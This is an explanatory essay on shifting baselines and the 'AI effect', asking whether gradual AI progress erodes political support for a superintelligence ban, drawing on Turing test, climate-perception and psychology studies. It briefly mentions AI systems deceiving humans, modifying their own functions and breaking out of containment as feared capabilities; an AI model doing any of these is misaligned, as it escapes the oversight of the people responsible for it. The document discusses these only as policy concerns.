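# Shifting baselines and the normalization of incremental AI capability gains

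## What does it mean for a baseline to shift?

A baseline shifts when the standard of comparison changes, so that what once looked extreme comes to look normal. The phrase comes from fisheries science. It is used in debates about artificial intelligence because AI improves through frequent releases, most of them a modest advance on the one before, and people may get used to each advance in turn. Normalization happens when a new condition comes to seem ordinary and stops prompting a response. The worry is partly political, because some scientists and legislators want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and a prohibition depends on people still wanting it when the technology is close.

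A Turing test result from 2025 illustrates the problem. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, tried it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. Their judges talked to both parties at once for five minutes. When the researchers told the model to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine about 50% of the time.

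Not much happened next. In November 2025 the technology writer Deni Ellis Béchard observed, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, that the achievement "barely made the news", and passed on a friend's guess that most people in 1995, shown today's systems, would have called them humanlike or better. The same month, in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company wrote that the test "went whooshing by" while daily life kept going. (The quiet was relative. The result did get some magazine coverage, such as Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*)

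A shifting baseline would explain the muted reaction, but so would several other things. Many people may not have heard about the result. OpenAI also wrote that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. Others may have heard and decided that the test measures little. Bergen now thinks it increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which is either a sensible revision or a case of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. And some people doubted the result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit and found that only one judge in 37 games mistook the machine for the human, though they used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5. The doubt about time limits was reasonable, but when Jones and Bergen lengthened their own games to fifteen minutes and switched to GPT-5, judges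 still picked out the machine in only 41% of them.

### Fish stocks and palm trees

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the idea of shifting baselines in a 1995 article about his own profession. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. As stocks shrank, each new generation started from a lower baseline. If a stock loses 30% during each of three successive careers, each scientist records a decline that is worrying but perhaps tolerable, while the stock has lost about two thirds overall. Each scientist's measurement is correct, but none of them compares the stock with its size at the start of the first career.

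Jared Diamond, a scientist who writes on the collapse of societies, made a related argument about Easter Island in the same year. In *Easter's End*, he suspected that the islanders never faced a clear choice about whether to cut down their last palm, because the forest disappeared over decades. People cleared one patch while trees grew back on another, so the change from year to year was hard to see. Only old people, remembering their childhoods, could have recognized how much had gone. By the end, palms were so few and small that they had no economic importance, and no one would have noticed the last one fall. Diamond later called this "creeping normalcy", a slow trend that people miss because ordinary ups and downs obscure it.

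Pauly's baseline shifts because people retire and their memories leave with them, while Diamond's can also shift within one person's life. The generational version can't explain much about AI yet, because less than two years separate GPT-4.5 from the models of late 2026, and nearly everyone who is watching now was watching then (staff turnover in a government office may be a partial exception). If the baseline for AI is moving, it is mostly moving in people who could remember the earlier one. The idea is also easier to check for AI than it was for fish, because old forecasts and test scores carry dates and so give a much better record of the earlier state than Pauly's colleagues had.

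Easter Island is a shaky example. Kloor (2014), in *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*, pointed to accumulating evidence against Diamond's history of the island, so it is safer to treat the palm as an illustration than as proof that creeping normalcy ruins societies. Diamond also gave a second explanation, which readers tend to forget. He wrote that any islander who warned about the trees would have lost to the carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose jobs depended on cutting them. Such an islander would already have noticed the change, so a better memory would not have helped.

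### The steps and the line

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label soon passes to newer systems. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December. Jones and Bergen could not use GPT-4.5 for their fifteen-minute replication because OpenAI had already retired it. Several other companies work at a similar pace, and in most months at least one of them releases something new. This pattern, in which capability arrives in many small public steps instead of a few large ones, is called gradualism.

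A fixed line is a limit on AI that its supporters set in advance and intend to keep however capable AI becomes. There are now at least two serious attempts to set such a limit on superintelligence, each at a different point.

The first is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and it now has more than 71,000. The signatories want a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

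The second is a bill in the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently, but it defines the term much more broadly. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill also applies to less capable systems that have what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include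 the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explained.

Both lines are less fixed than they look. Someone has to judge whether a model matches "human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks", and Béchard's imagined observer from 1995 might say that models already on sale do. A literal reader of the clause on deceiving humans might also apply it to current models, since GPT-4.5 persuaded most of its judges that it was a person. If regulators raise their standard for "human-level" as models improve, the law could come to cover only more and more capable systems without any change in its wording. The Statement is weak in a different way, because one of its two conditions is public "buy-in", which people might give merely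 because they had got used to AI. Scientific consensus would then be the only remaining barrier.

### The claim in four steps

The argument that gradual progress wears down a prohibition usually comes as a single thought. It is really a chain:

1. Capability rises in small steps.
2. People's reference point, the level of performance against which they judge a new system, rises with it.
3. Alarm fades, because no new system stands out far enough from the last.
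4. A fixed line loses its defenders.

Each step can fail while the others hold, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gives each of the four steps a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain only about 41%.

A baseline shifts through small steps, and GPT-4.5's passing the test was arguably one of them. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when prompted to play a character and 36% without one. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that was given no character, scored 21% in the same experiments, so much of the gap between 21% and 73% came from the prompt. In an earlier and easier version of the test, where the judge talks to one partner at a time, judges had correctly identified GPT-4 only 46% of the time, as Temtsin and colleagues recount. Other abilities may not improve so gradually, and this explanation wouldn't apply to a real jump.

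The reference point may also lag behind what AI can do. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the Turing test in Finnish in May 2026 with the newer ChatGPT 5.2, expecting the model to fail. It passed. Of 36 judges, 17 finished with the right answer, 16 with the wrong one and 3 undecided. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human, and these judges were right twice and wrong fifteen times. Their idea of what a machine could do was out of date, even though 83% of the people who had signed up for the study said they used language models. The study was small, and it tested what people believed about AI rather than what would impress them. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that expectations rise smoothly with each release, because some people have not yet found out what the newer models can do.

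Familiarity doesn't necessarily bring calm, either. Staff at AI companies see new models before almost anyone else and have the best chance to get used to them, yet several endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees are few and self-selected, so their views don't show how the average employee feels, but they do show that people can remain alarmed despite daily exposure.

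The last step also needs its own evidence. A person may find today's models unremarkable and still want a ban on something far beyond them, just as someone who drives every day can support a speed limit. People can also stop defending a limit for reasons unrelated to baselines. President Donald Trump, who opposes international control of AI, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That is an argument about a race with China, and it would be just as strong if people were still astonished by every advance.

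### Three parts of political will

Political will is the readiness to adopt and enforce a rule. It has three parts that often diverge: what people think of the rule, how much they care about it compared with other issues, and what officials do.

Useful evidence about attitudes comes from asking comparable samples the same question in the same words over several years. A single poll can't show that an attitude has faded, however lopsided the result. The question also has to be about the prohibition itself rather than about worry over AI, because a worried person may think a ban unworkable.

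Priority is harder to measure. It shows in the problems people name without being given a list, the issues that change their votes, and the time and money they give. The 71,390 signatures on the Statement are weak evidence of priority, because signing takes a minute and the signers chose themselves. Politicians' behavior is somewhat better evidence. According to the Associated Press, potential presidential candidates were hurrying to release AI proposals in September 2026, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought voters had stopped caring.

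Decisions are the easiest part to observe and the easiest to misread. They include laws, votes, budgets and enforcement, along with what companies release or hold back. So far they offer little encouragement to supporters of a ban. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, wrote that the Sanders–Casar bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. In Britain, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the government to support a ban, but the government did not think it the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Decisions can also change while public opinion stays the same. Organizations sometimes come to accept breaches of their own safety norms because no disaster has followed, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026)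 traces this pattern in AI companies.

These refusals are not yet evidence that political will has faded, because a government that never supported a ban has not abandoned one. If anything, the number of prominent defenders has grown. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He did so on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. This counts against the simplest version of the four-step claim, in which each release leaves the line with fewer defenders. A more careful version could still be true, because support may have grown and still be smaller than if the same capability had arrived all at once. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the nearest substitutes are experiments that vary what people compare a new system with, and comparisons between releases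 that startled the public and those that did not.

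## Why does gradual change go unnoticed?

The boiling frog story is false as biology. In it, a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that is slowly heated, until it cooks. A real frog that lands in boiling water dies, and one in slowly warming water gets out when the water becomes too hot. Researchers in São Paulo tested a version of this in 2018, using a dry container instead of a pot of water. All 15 of their normally hydrated bullfrogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C. The speed of heating made no difference, which suggests that the bullfrogs had a fixed temperature limit. A few German experiments in the 1870s did report frogs that never tried to leave, but the heating in those took an hour and a half or more.

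The boiling frog story can't show whether people overlook gradual change. Much of the useful evidence comes from research on the climate, which changes slowly and leaves good records.

### A lake that stopped freezing

Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, learned from long-term residents and old newspapers that skating on the local Lake Carnegie had declined sharply over the past century. The research team's account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, describes a sense of loss in the town. Princeton University (2021) reported that Liu found a similar decline in 19 other lakes around the world that freeze only in some years. Princeton has no dramatic floods or wildfires, so the lake was one of the few places where residents could see the climate changing.

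In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a yes-or-no record of this kind makes a stronger impression on people than temperatures do. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated both sets of data to have equally strong trends over time.

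People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Overall, the groups' averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40, N = 799, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), according to the paper's abstract. In a random pair with one person from each group, the lake viewer would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The lake viewers also thought the temperature had risen more, even though they had seen no temperatures.

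To find the reason, researchers asked participants in a follow-up study (N = 398) whether they saw a changepoint, a moment when the pattern obviously shifted. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and the lake viewers agreed more closely on the year. The underlying trend was gradual, so the sudden shift was an illusion. It probably arises because people see a boundary where a run of mostly frozen winters gives way to a run of mostly ice-free ones.

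The illusion may not be the whole explanation. In both groups, people who saw a changepoint rated the impact higher, but the researchers could not assign anyone to see one, and *Informing the Boiling Frog* acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a part. A lake without ice also means no skating, while a warmer average winter has no such obvious consequence. More importantly, participants saw eighty years in one picture, so they had no time to get used to a gradual change. The experiments show that a slow trend is harder to read from a chart than a yes-or-no record, but even the people who saw temperatures rated the impact above the middle of the scale, which doesn't suggest apathy.

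In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey, a co-author of the lake study, recommends such yes-or-no markers to anyone who has to explain climate change, with white Christmases as one example. Dubey also praises the "climate stripes", which show each year's temperature as a band of color from blue to red. However, *Know Your Stripes?* found no evidence that the stripes made people's knowledge of temperatures more accurate, and people who saw them for the first time overestimated past and future warming by more than other participants did. Liu and colleagues point out that their own method doesn't involve selective presentation of data, but a communicator who picks the lake chart for its effect is still choosing a chart that makes people see a sudden change that didn't happen.

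A comparable marker for AI would be a yearly record of whether any model could do a fixed task. The Turing test is roughly a marker of this kind, and GPT-4.5 passed it to little public reaction, so crossing a threshold is not enough to make people notice. The lake was a better marker partly because anyone can see whether it has frozen, while a pass at the Turing test is open to dispute. The lake chart also showed the earlier winters, so viewers could see what used to be normal, and the town had lost something it enjoyed.

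A fixed line on superintelligence is a yes-or-no marker, but not a very helpful one for keeping people alert. Until someone crosses it, the answer each year is "not yet", however close the best models have come. Supporters of a ban who wanted to use the lake effect would need a series of markers well short of the line.

### Five cold winters

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how people get used to ongoing change by testing whether they tweet less about unusual temperatures when their area has already had several years of them. They counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the local average for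 that week in 1981–1990.

It does. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the old average set off extra talk about the weather at first, but the extra talk had disappeared after about five years of such weeks. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. From the cold-weather results the researchers derived the baseline that people appear to use:

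$$B_y=\sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\,T_{y-k}$$

Here $B_y$ is what people treat as normal in year $y$, $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature anomaly $k$ years earlier, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. What people treat as normal depends only on the weather from two to eight years ago, and most heavily on the weather from two to four years ago.

If the temperature rises by the same amount every year, people's baseline eventually rises just as fast, a few years behind, and the gap between them stops growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year and the average lag is four years. The weather will seem 0.2 °C too warm after ten years, and still 0.2 °C too warm after eighty, when the true warming is 4 °C. How warm the weather seems therefore depends on the speed of the warming, not the total. Moore and colleagues applied their formula to projections for a high-emissions future and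 found that American temperatures would stay only slightly above the moving baseline all century. In 26% of years, on average, the weather would seem cooler than normal.

People stopped remarking on unusual weather, but it continued to bother them. When the researchers scored the mood of tweets that contained no weather words, they found it was still worse in unusually cold weeks, and in unusually hot and humid ones, after five to ten years of exposure. This matters more for the argument about AI than the five-year figure, because it shows that a reference point can move without taking the discomfort away. The parallel is loose, since a bad mood in a cold week isn't alarm about the climate. A drop in tweets also doesn't show that people stopped noticing the weather, since someone can notice a fifth cold January and not think it worth a post.

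### What newcomers never saw

Moore's Twitter users show personal forgetting, in which people stop using their own earlier experience as their standard. Generational forgetting, as among Pauly's fisheries scientists, happens when newcomers never had that experience. For example, a student who lives in Princeton only during a run of mild winters never skates on Lake Carnegie and doesn't miss it. A reminder may be enough for someone who has forgotten, but a newcomer has to learn about the past from records or older people, as Liu did.

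Generational forgetting has barely begun with AI. The oldest children born since OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, are four. But the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would be permanent, so people who can't remember a time before capable AI would eventually have to maintain it. To them, a machine that writes, talks and passes for a person would be about as ordinary as a telephone, and their parents' reactions in 2022 might not mean much. If the ban had worked, they would also have spent their lives with AI just below its limit, so a system slightly above it could look like a small and harmless step.

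This is conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. Many people born after 1945 have campaigned for nuclear disarmament, though they have never lived without nuclear weapons. Children who grow up with AI may also know its failures better than their parents do. They are more likely to lack a sense of what it replaced. If people stop doing something for themselves because a machine does it, a child who never saw them do it has no reason to see the change as a loss.

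Either way, the generational effect bears less on whether Congress passes a ban than on whether a ban would last.

### Misconduct that worsens by degrees

Gradual change might also affect what people will approve, which is closer to politics than how they read a chart of a lake. A well-known study seemed to show this effect, but one of its two authors no longer stands by the study.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, paid 76 people to check estimates of how much money was in jars of pennies that each held about $10. Checkers earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better. But a computer rechecked one in ten at random, and checkers lost $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. In the abrupt group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. In the gradual group, they rose by about 40 cents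 a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the abrupt group.

In a second experiment, 74 participants estimated the contents of the last few jars themselves. Those in the gradual version guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt version. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the gradual change had altered people's perception as well as their willingness to sign.

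These numbers should now carry almost no weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of a representative study from the paper had not confirmed its results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. According to the same page, Gino helped collect the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

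Research on people's own dishonesty is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research in which people cheated at double the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reported on four experiments that found evidence against a gradual slide into corruption. Neither can substitute for the jar study, which was about tolerating someone else's misconduct. A regulator may still accept from an AI company in small steps what it would have refused all at once, but the jar study gives no reason to believe this.

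### When threats become rarer

A shifting standard can also make people more alarmed. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students a series of 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. After the first 200 faces, the researchers made threatening ones rarer for some students. Those students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. As unethical research proposals became rarer, other participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

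If AI companies make serious misbehavior by their models less common, people who watch for it may begin to count smaller lapses and could stay just as alarmed even though the danger has fallen.

The same process also runs in the other direction. Levari and colleagues showed students dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, students called more of the borderline dots blue. When the researchers instead increased the share of dots in the blue half of the range from 6% to 50%, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, describes a related effect in which seeing many thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for women. Impressive AI feats are becoming more common, so people may become slower to call a borderline feat impressive.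 Alarming AI incidents may or may not be becoming more common. If they become rarer, people may at the same time start calling more borderline incidents alarming.

One of the dot experiments compared gradual and sudden change. For some of its 37 students, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% in stages, and for others it fell all at once. Both groups widened their idea of blue by about the same amount. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that people's standards shift as they spend time with the new mixture, whether that mixture arrived gradually or all at once. If that is right, AI that arrived in a single leap would also come to look ordinary, though the process would start later.

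Nor was it enough to ask people to keep their standard still. Levari and colleagues told some students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who managed it best. The offer made the shift smaller but did not remove it. An official who has to decide, year after year, whether a model matches "human cognitive performance" faces a similar task, though with better tools. The students had only their memory to go by, while an official can write down a test in advance and keep using it. (The students in the dot and face experiments were all at Harvard. Older adults seem to shift their standards less, which may be good news for legislatures.)

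### From weather to AI

These studies measured ratings of charts, posts about the weather, and judgments of pennies, dots and faces. None asked anyone about a ban. Even in climate research, people who notice a change may not change their views about it. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyzed survey answers from 1,605 people about the weather of 2022. Those who had lived through more record-hot days were more likely to think the year's daytime heat was worse than before, but the study detected no effect on their belief in climate change. Moore and colleagues found a link between recent local temperatures and belief in climate change across counties, but they called it an initial result and left the connection with support for climate policy to later work.

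The timescale doesn't carry over to AI either. Applied literally in late 2026, Moore's formula would put the public's baseline between 2018 and 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, so today's models ought to astonish nearly everyone. If they don't, either people are unimpressed for some other reason or the baseline moves much faster for AI than for weather. It might well move faster, because people can encounter AI much more often. The third week of January comes once a year, so it takes five years to experience five cold ones, while someone who uses a chatbot every day has five experiences in a working week. The weather data can't show whether people adjust to the passing years or to the number of encounters, because for weather the two increase together.

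AI progress also lacks much of the noise that hides a warming trend. A cold winter often follows a mild one, but companies try not to release a flagship model that is worse than the last, and they give each new model a name, a release date and a lot of publicity.

A lagging baseline does not by itself make surprise fade. Under Moore's formula, steady progress would surprise people about equally each year, and accelerating progress would surprise them more. Their surprise would fade only if progress slowed or their baseline began to catch up faster than it does for the weather. The four-step argument holds for AI only if one of these is true, and gradual improvement alone doesn't imply either.

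## Why does an ability stop counting as intelligence once a machine has it?

People can remember what AI could do three years ago, notice that it now does far more, and still be unimpressed because they have changed their minds about what the new ability proves. This is called the AI effect, and unlike the shift in Moore's weather data, it doesn't depend on forgetting.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this pattern in about 1970. He is usually quoted as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but *CV*, a page of his website, gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about people, not the research field called artificial intelligence. Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do has to be something else.

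Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, saw the same habit throughout the field's history. Whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a "chorus of critics" replied that it wasn't thinking, according to a passage reprinted in Daring Fireball (2016). In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people who understand how a system works tend to dismiss it as just computation. Brooks's explanation differs from Tesler's. If pride is the cause, people should discount a machine's ability whether or not they know how it works, but if understanding is the cause, they should go on seeing an ability as intelligent when nobody can explain it.

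Under some definitions of AI, a task leaves the field once computers do it as well as people. The computer scientist Elaine Rich defined AI as the attempt to get computers to do what people, "at the moment", do better. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that this ties the term to whatever humans still do best.

McCorduck was too optimistic in believing that the argument was over. She saw the issue as "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking, and thought it faded once a generation of intellectuals who based their identity on their intelligence grew too old to keep arguing.

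### From chess to the Riemann hypothesis

In the 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander writes that scientists writing about AI in the 1970s sometimes suggested that a machine able to beat humans at chess would be truly intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Critics answered that the machine merely searched through enormous numbers of moves, and people stopped treating chess as a sign of thought.

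The Winograd schemas came next. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The cake didn't fit in the tin because it was too big." A reader knows that "it" is the cake, and that it would be the tin if the last word were "small". In the 2010s, several AI scientists said that no machine could solve such puzzles without true understanding. When one of OpenAI's GPT models solved them, some of the scientists suspected that its training data had contained the answers. Alexander grants that they may have been right, but adds that nobody now doubts that these models can handle pronouns, and nobody takes the skill for the essence of intellect either. (The account is from memory, and Alexander couldn't recall which GPT it was.)

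Turing predicted that within fifty years the public would have no qualms about describing computers as "thinking", as The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* explains. He was arguably right about casual speech, since people now say that a chatbot is thinking without expecting an argument. They seem more hesitant when they consider the question carefully. In 2024, Alexander predicted that a model would soon pass the Turing test without fanfare and that people would respond by deciding the test was wrong. GPT-4.5 passed the next year, and Bergen revised his view of the test. He told UC San Diego that the models had won by making humanlike mistakes, not by the logical problem-solving that he thinks Turing had in mind. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Large language models pass the Turing test* wanted to withhold the verdict until a model had passed under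 other conditions. However, Johnson reported that four other scholars at the same university spent a year debating whether AI had reached general intelligence and argued in *Nature* that it had.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the clearest case of a milestone named in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalled that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's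 Claude model to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Critics could dismiss Deep Blue as "brute force", but that objection doesn't fit the AI systems Pagel (2026) describes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. Those systems proposed strategies, broke the problem into smaller claims and abandoned dead ends, much as a research team would. The objections therefore changed. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede stress that mathematicians have traditionally wanted proofs they can understand and share. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues instead that mathematicians should decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing. Introducing the essay on his blog, Aaronson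 called this "a final stronghold" for humans.

These are mostly arguments about what mathematics is for. Very few of the people making them deny that the machine did something intelligent, and several mathematicians said outright that it had. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest mental work there is. Online readers also defended the models, which Tesler's theorem would not have predicted. Aaronson announced the news under the headline *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, an ironic use of a dismissive 2021 name for language models. So many readers took it literally and scolded him for belittling the models that he added a note to explain the joke.

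### What people prize after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of the AI effect in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of these, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They considered the other ten, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love, distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed the split, as respondents saw a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large one on the rest.

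In the main test, half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and the other half read one about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential each of a set of attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In another experiment, researchers only told participants that AI was improving, and the result was the same.

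Santoro and Monin had expected people to rate shared attributes, such as logic and language, as less essential to being human once machines had them, but people didn't. This counts against a simple reading of Tesler, on which an ability loses its value as soon as a machine acquires it. It doesn't refute him, because the question was about human nature, and someone can think logic is essential to being human and still deny that a machine really uses it.

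For the same reason, the studies provide little evidence about whether people see AI as dangerous. Someone who decides that love matters more than they used to think hasn't said whether AI is safe or whether a government should ban some of it. The change could even make a ban more attractive, if people come to feel that they have something distinctive to protect.

The studies also predate ChatGPT. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use such tools every day have stopped feeling threatened, but leave the question open. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) later found that after exposure to language models, people considered mental attributes less unique to humans, though they also rated their own minds more highly. The two findings are compatible,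 since an attribute can be essential to humans without being unique to them. But people who grant that machines share more of these attributes are not obviously changing the standard to exclude machines.

### Mimicry, pride and mechanism

Alexander offered three explanations for the AI effect and endorsed all of them. People may have learned that intelligence is unexpectedly easy to mimic. They may be too proud to credit a machine with it. And "intelligence" may be an empty concept, because every intelligent act is made of parts that don't look intelligent, so anything people understand in detail starts to look like search, statistics or pattern matching. Alexander suspected the last explanation was the deepest.

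The explanation that a machine is only mimicking intelligence fits conversation best. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple rules, fooled some of its first users. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges still chose it as the human about 23% of the time, slightly more often than they chose GPT-4o. A test on which ELIZA can outscore GPT-4o is at least partly measuring something that simple rules can produce. But mimicry can't explain the Riemann proof, because Lean rejects a proof that only resembles a correct one.

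There is experimental evidence for the pride explanation. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people like the same artwork less, find it less creative and feel less awe when they believe an AI made it. The artwork doesn't change, so its quality can't be the reason. The effect was stronger among people who believed that creativity belongs only to humans, as we would expect if pride were the cause. That supports pride over the possibility that the label simply makes people imagine a mechanical process, which would favor Alexander's third explanation.

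The third explanation, Brooks's, is that an achievement loses its glamour once people understand it. This suits Deep Blue, whose method anyone could describe in a sentence, but the Riemann proof is a problem for it. No human has read the whole proof, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, recounts the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yet people who discount the proof do so because nobody understands it, whereas critics discounted Deep Blue because its method was too transparent. This contrast doesn't show that some critics will mark down anything, since the two groups are mostly different people and were judging different things (a machine's mind in 1997, the worth of a proof in 2026).

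### Correcting a test or moving a goalpost

A good defense of these revisions is that a test should be dropped when a machine passes it without having what the test was meant to detect. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) answers the charge of moving goalposts by saying that the revisions may "simply reflect an increasing understanding of what intelligence is". Alexander concedes much of this, since nobody should have concluded from ELIZA that the problem of intelligence was solved.

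Probability theory shows when the defense works. Let $I$ be the claim that a machine is intelligent and $X$ the event that it passes the test. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid X)}{P(\neg I\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid I)}{P(X\mid \neg I)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much passing the test should change someone's belief that a machine is intelligent. Suppose a scientist in the 1970s thought that an intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of beating the chess champion and an unintelligent one a 5% chance. The fraction is 18, so a win would raise the scientist's belief that the machine is intelligent from 10% to 67%. Deep Blue then showed that fast search is enough to beat the champion. If the scientist now gives an unintelligent machine a 75% chance, the fraction falls to 1.2, and the same win raises the belief from 10% to only about 12%.

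So a result can legitimately discredit the test that produced it. But the scientist needs a reason for the new figure, and it can't be that the machine is obviously unintelligent, because that is in dispute. With Deep Blue there was an independent reason, since its engineers could explain how it chose its moves and it could do nothing except play chess.

A simpler check is whether the revision was already justified before anyone knew the result. The AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from intelligence in the 2019 paper that introduced his ARC test. When an OpenAI model partly overcame that test in 2024, anyone who used the distinction to play down the score was applying a standard published five years earlier.

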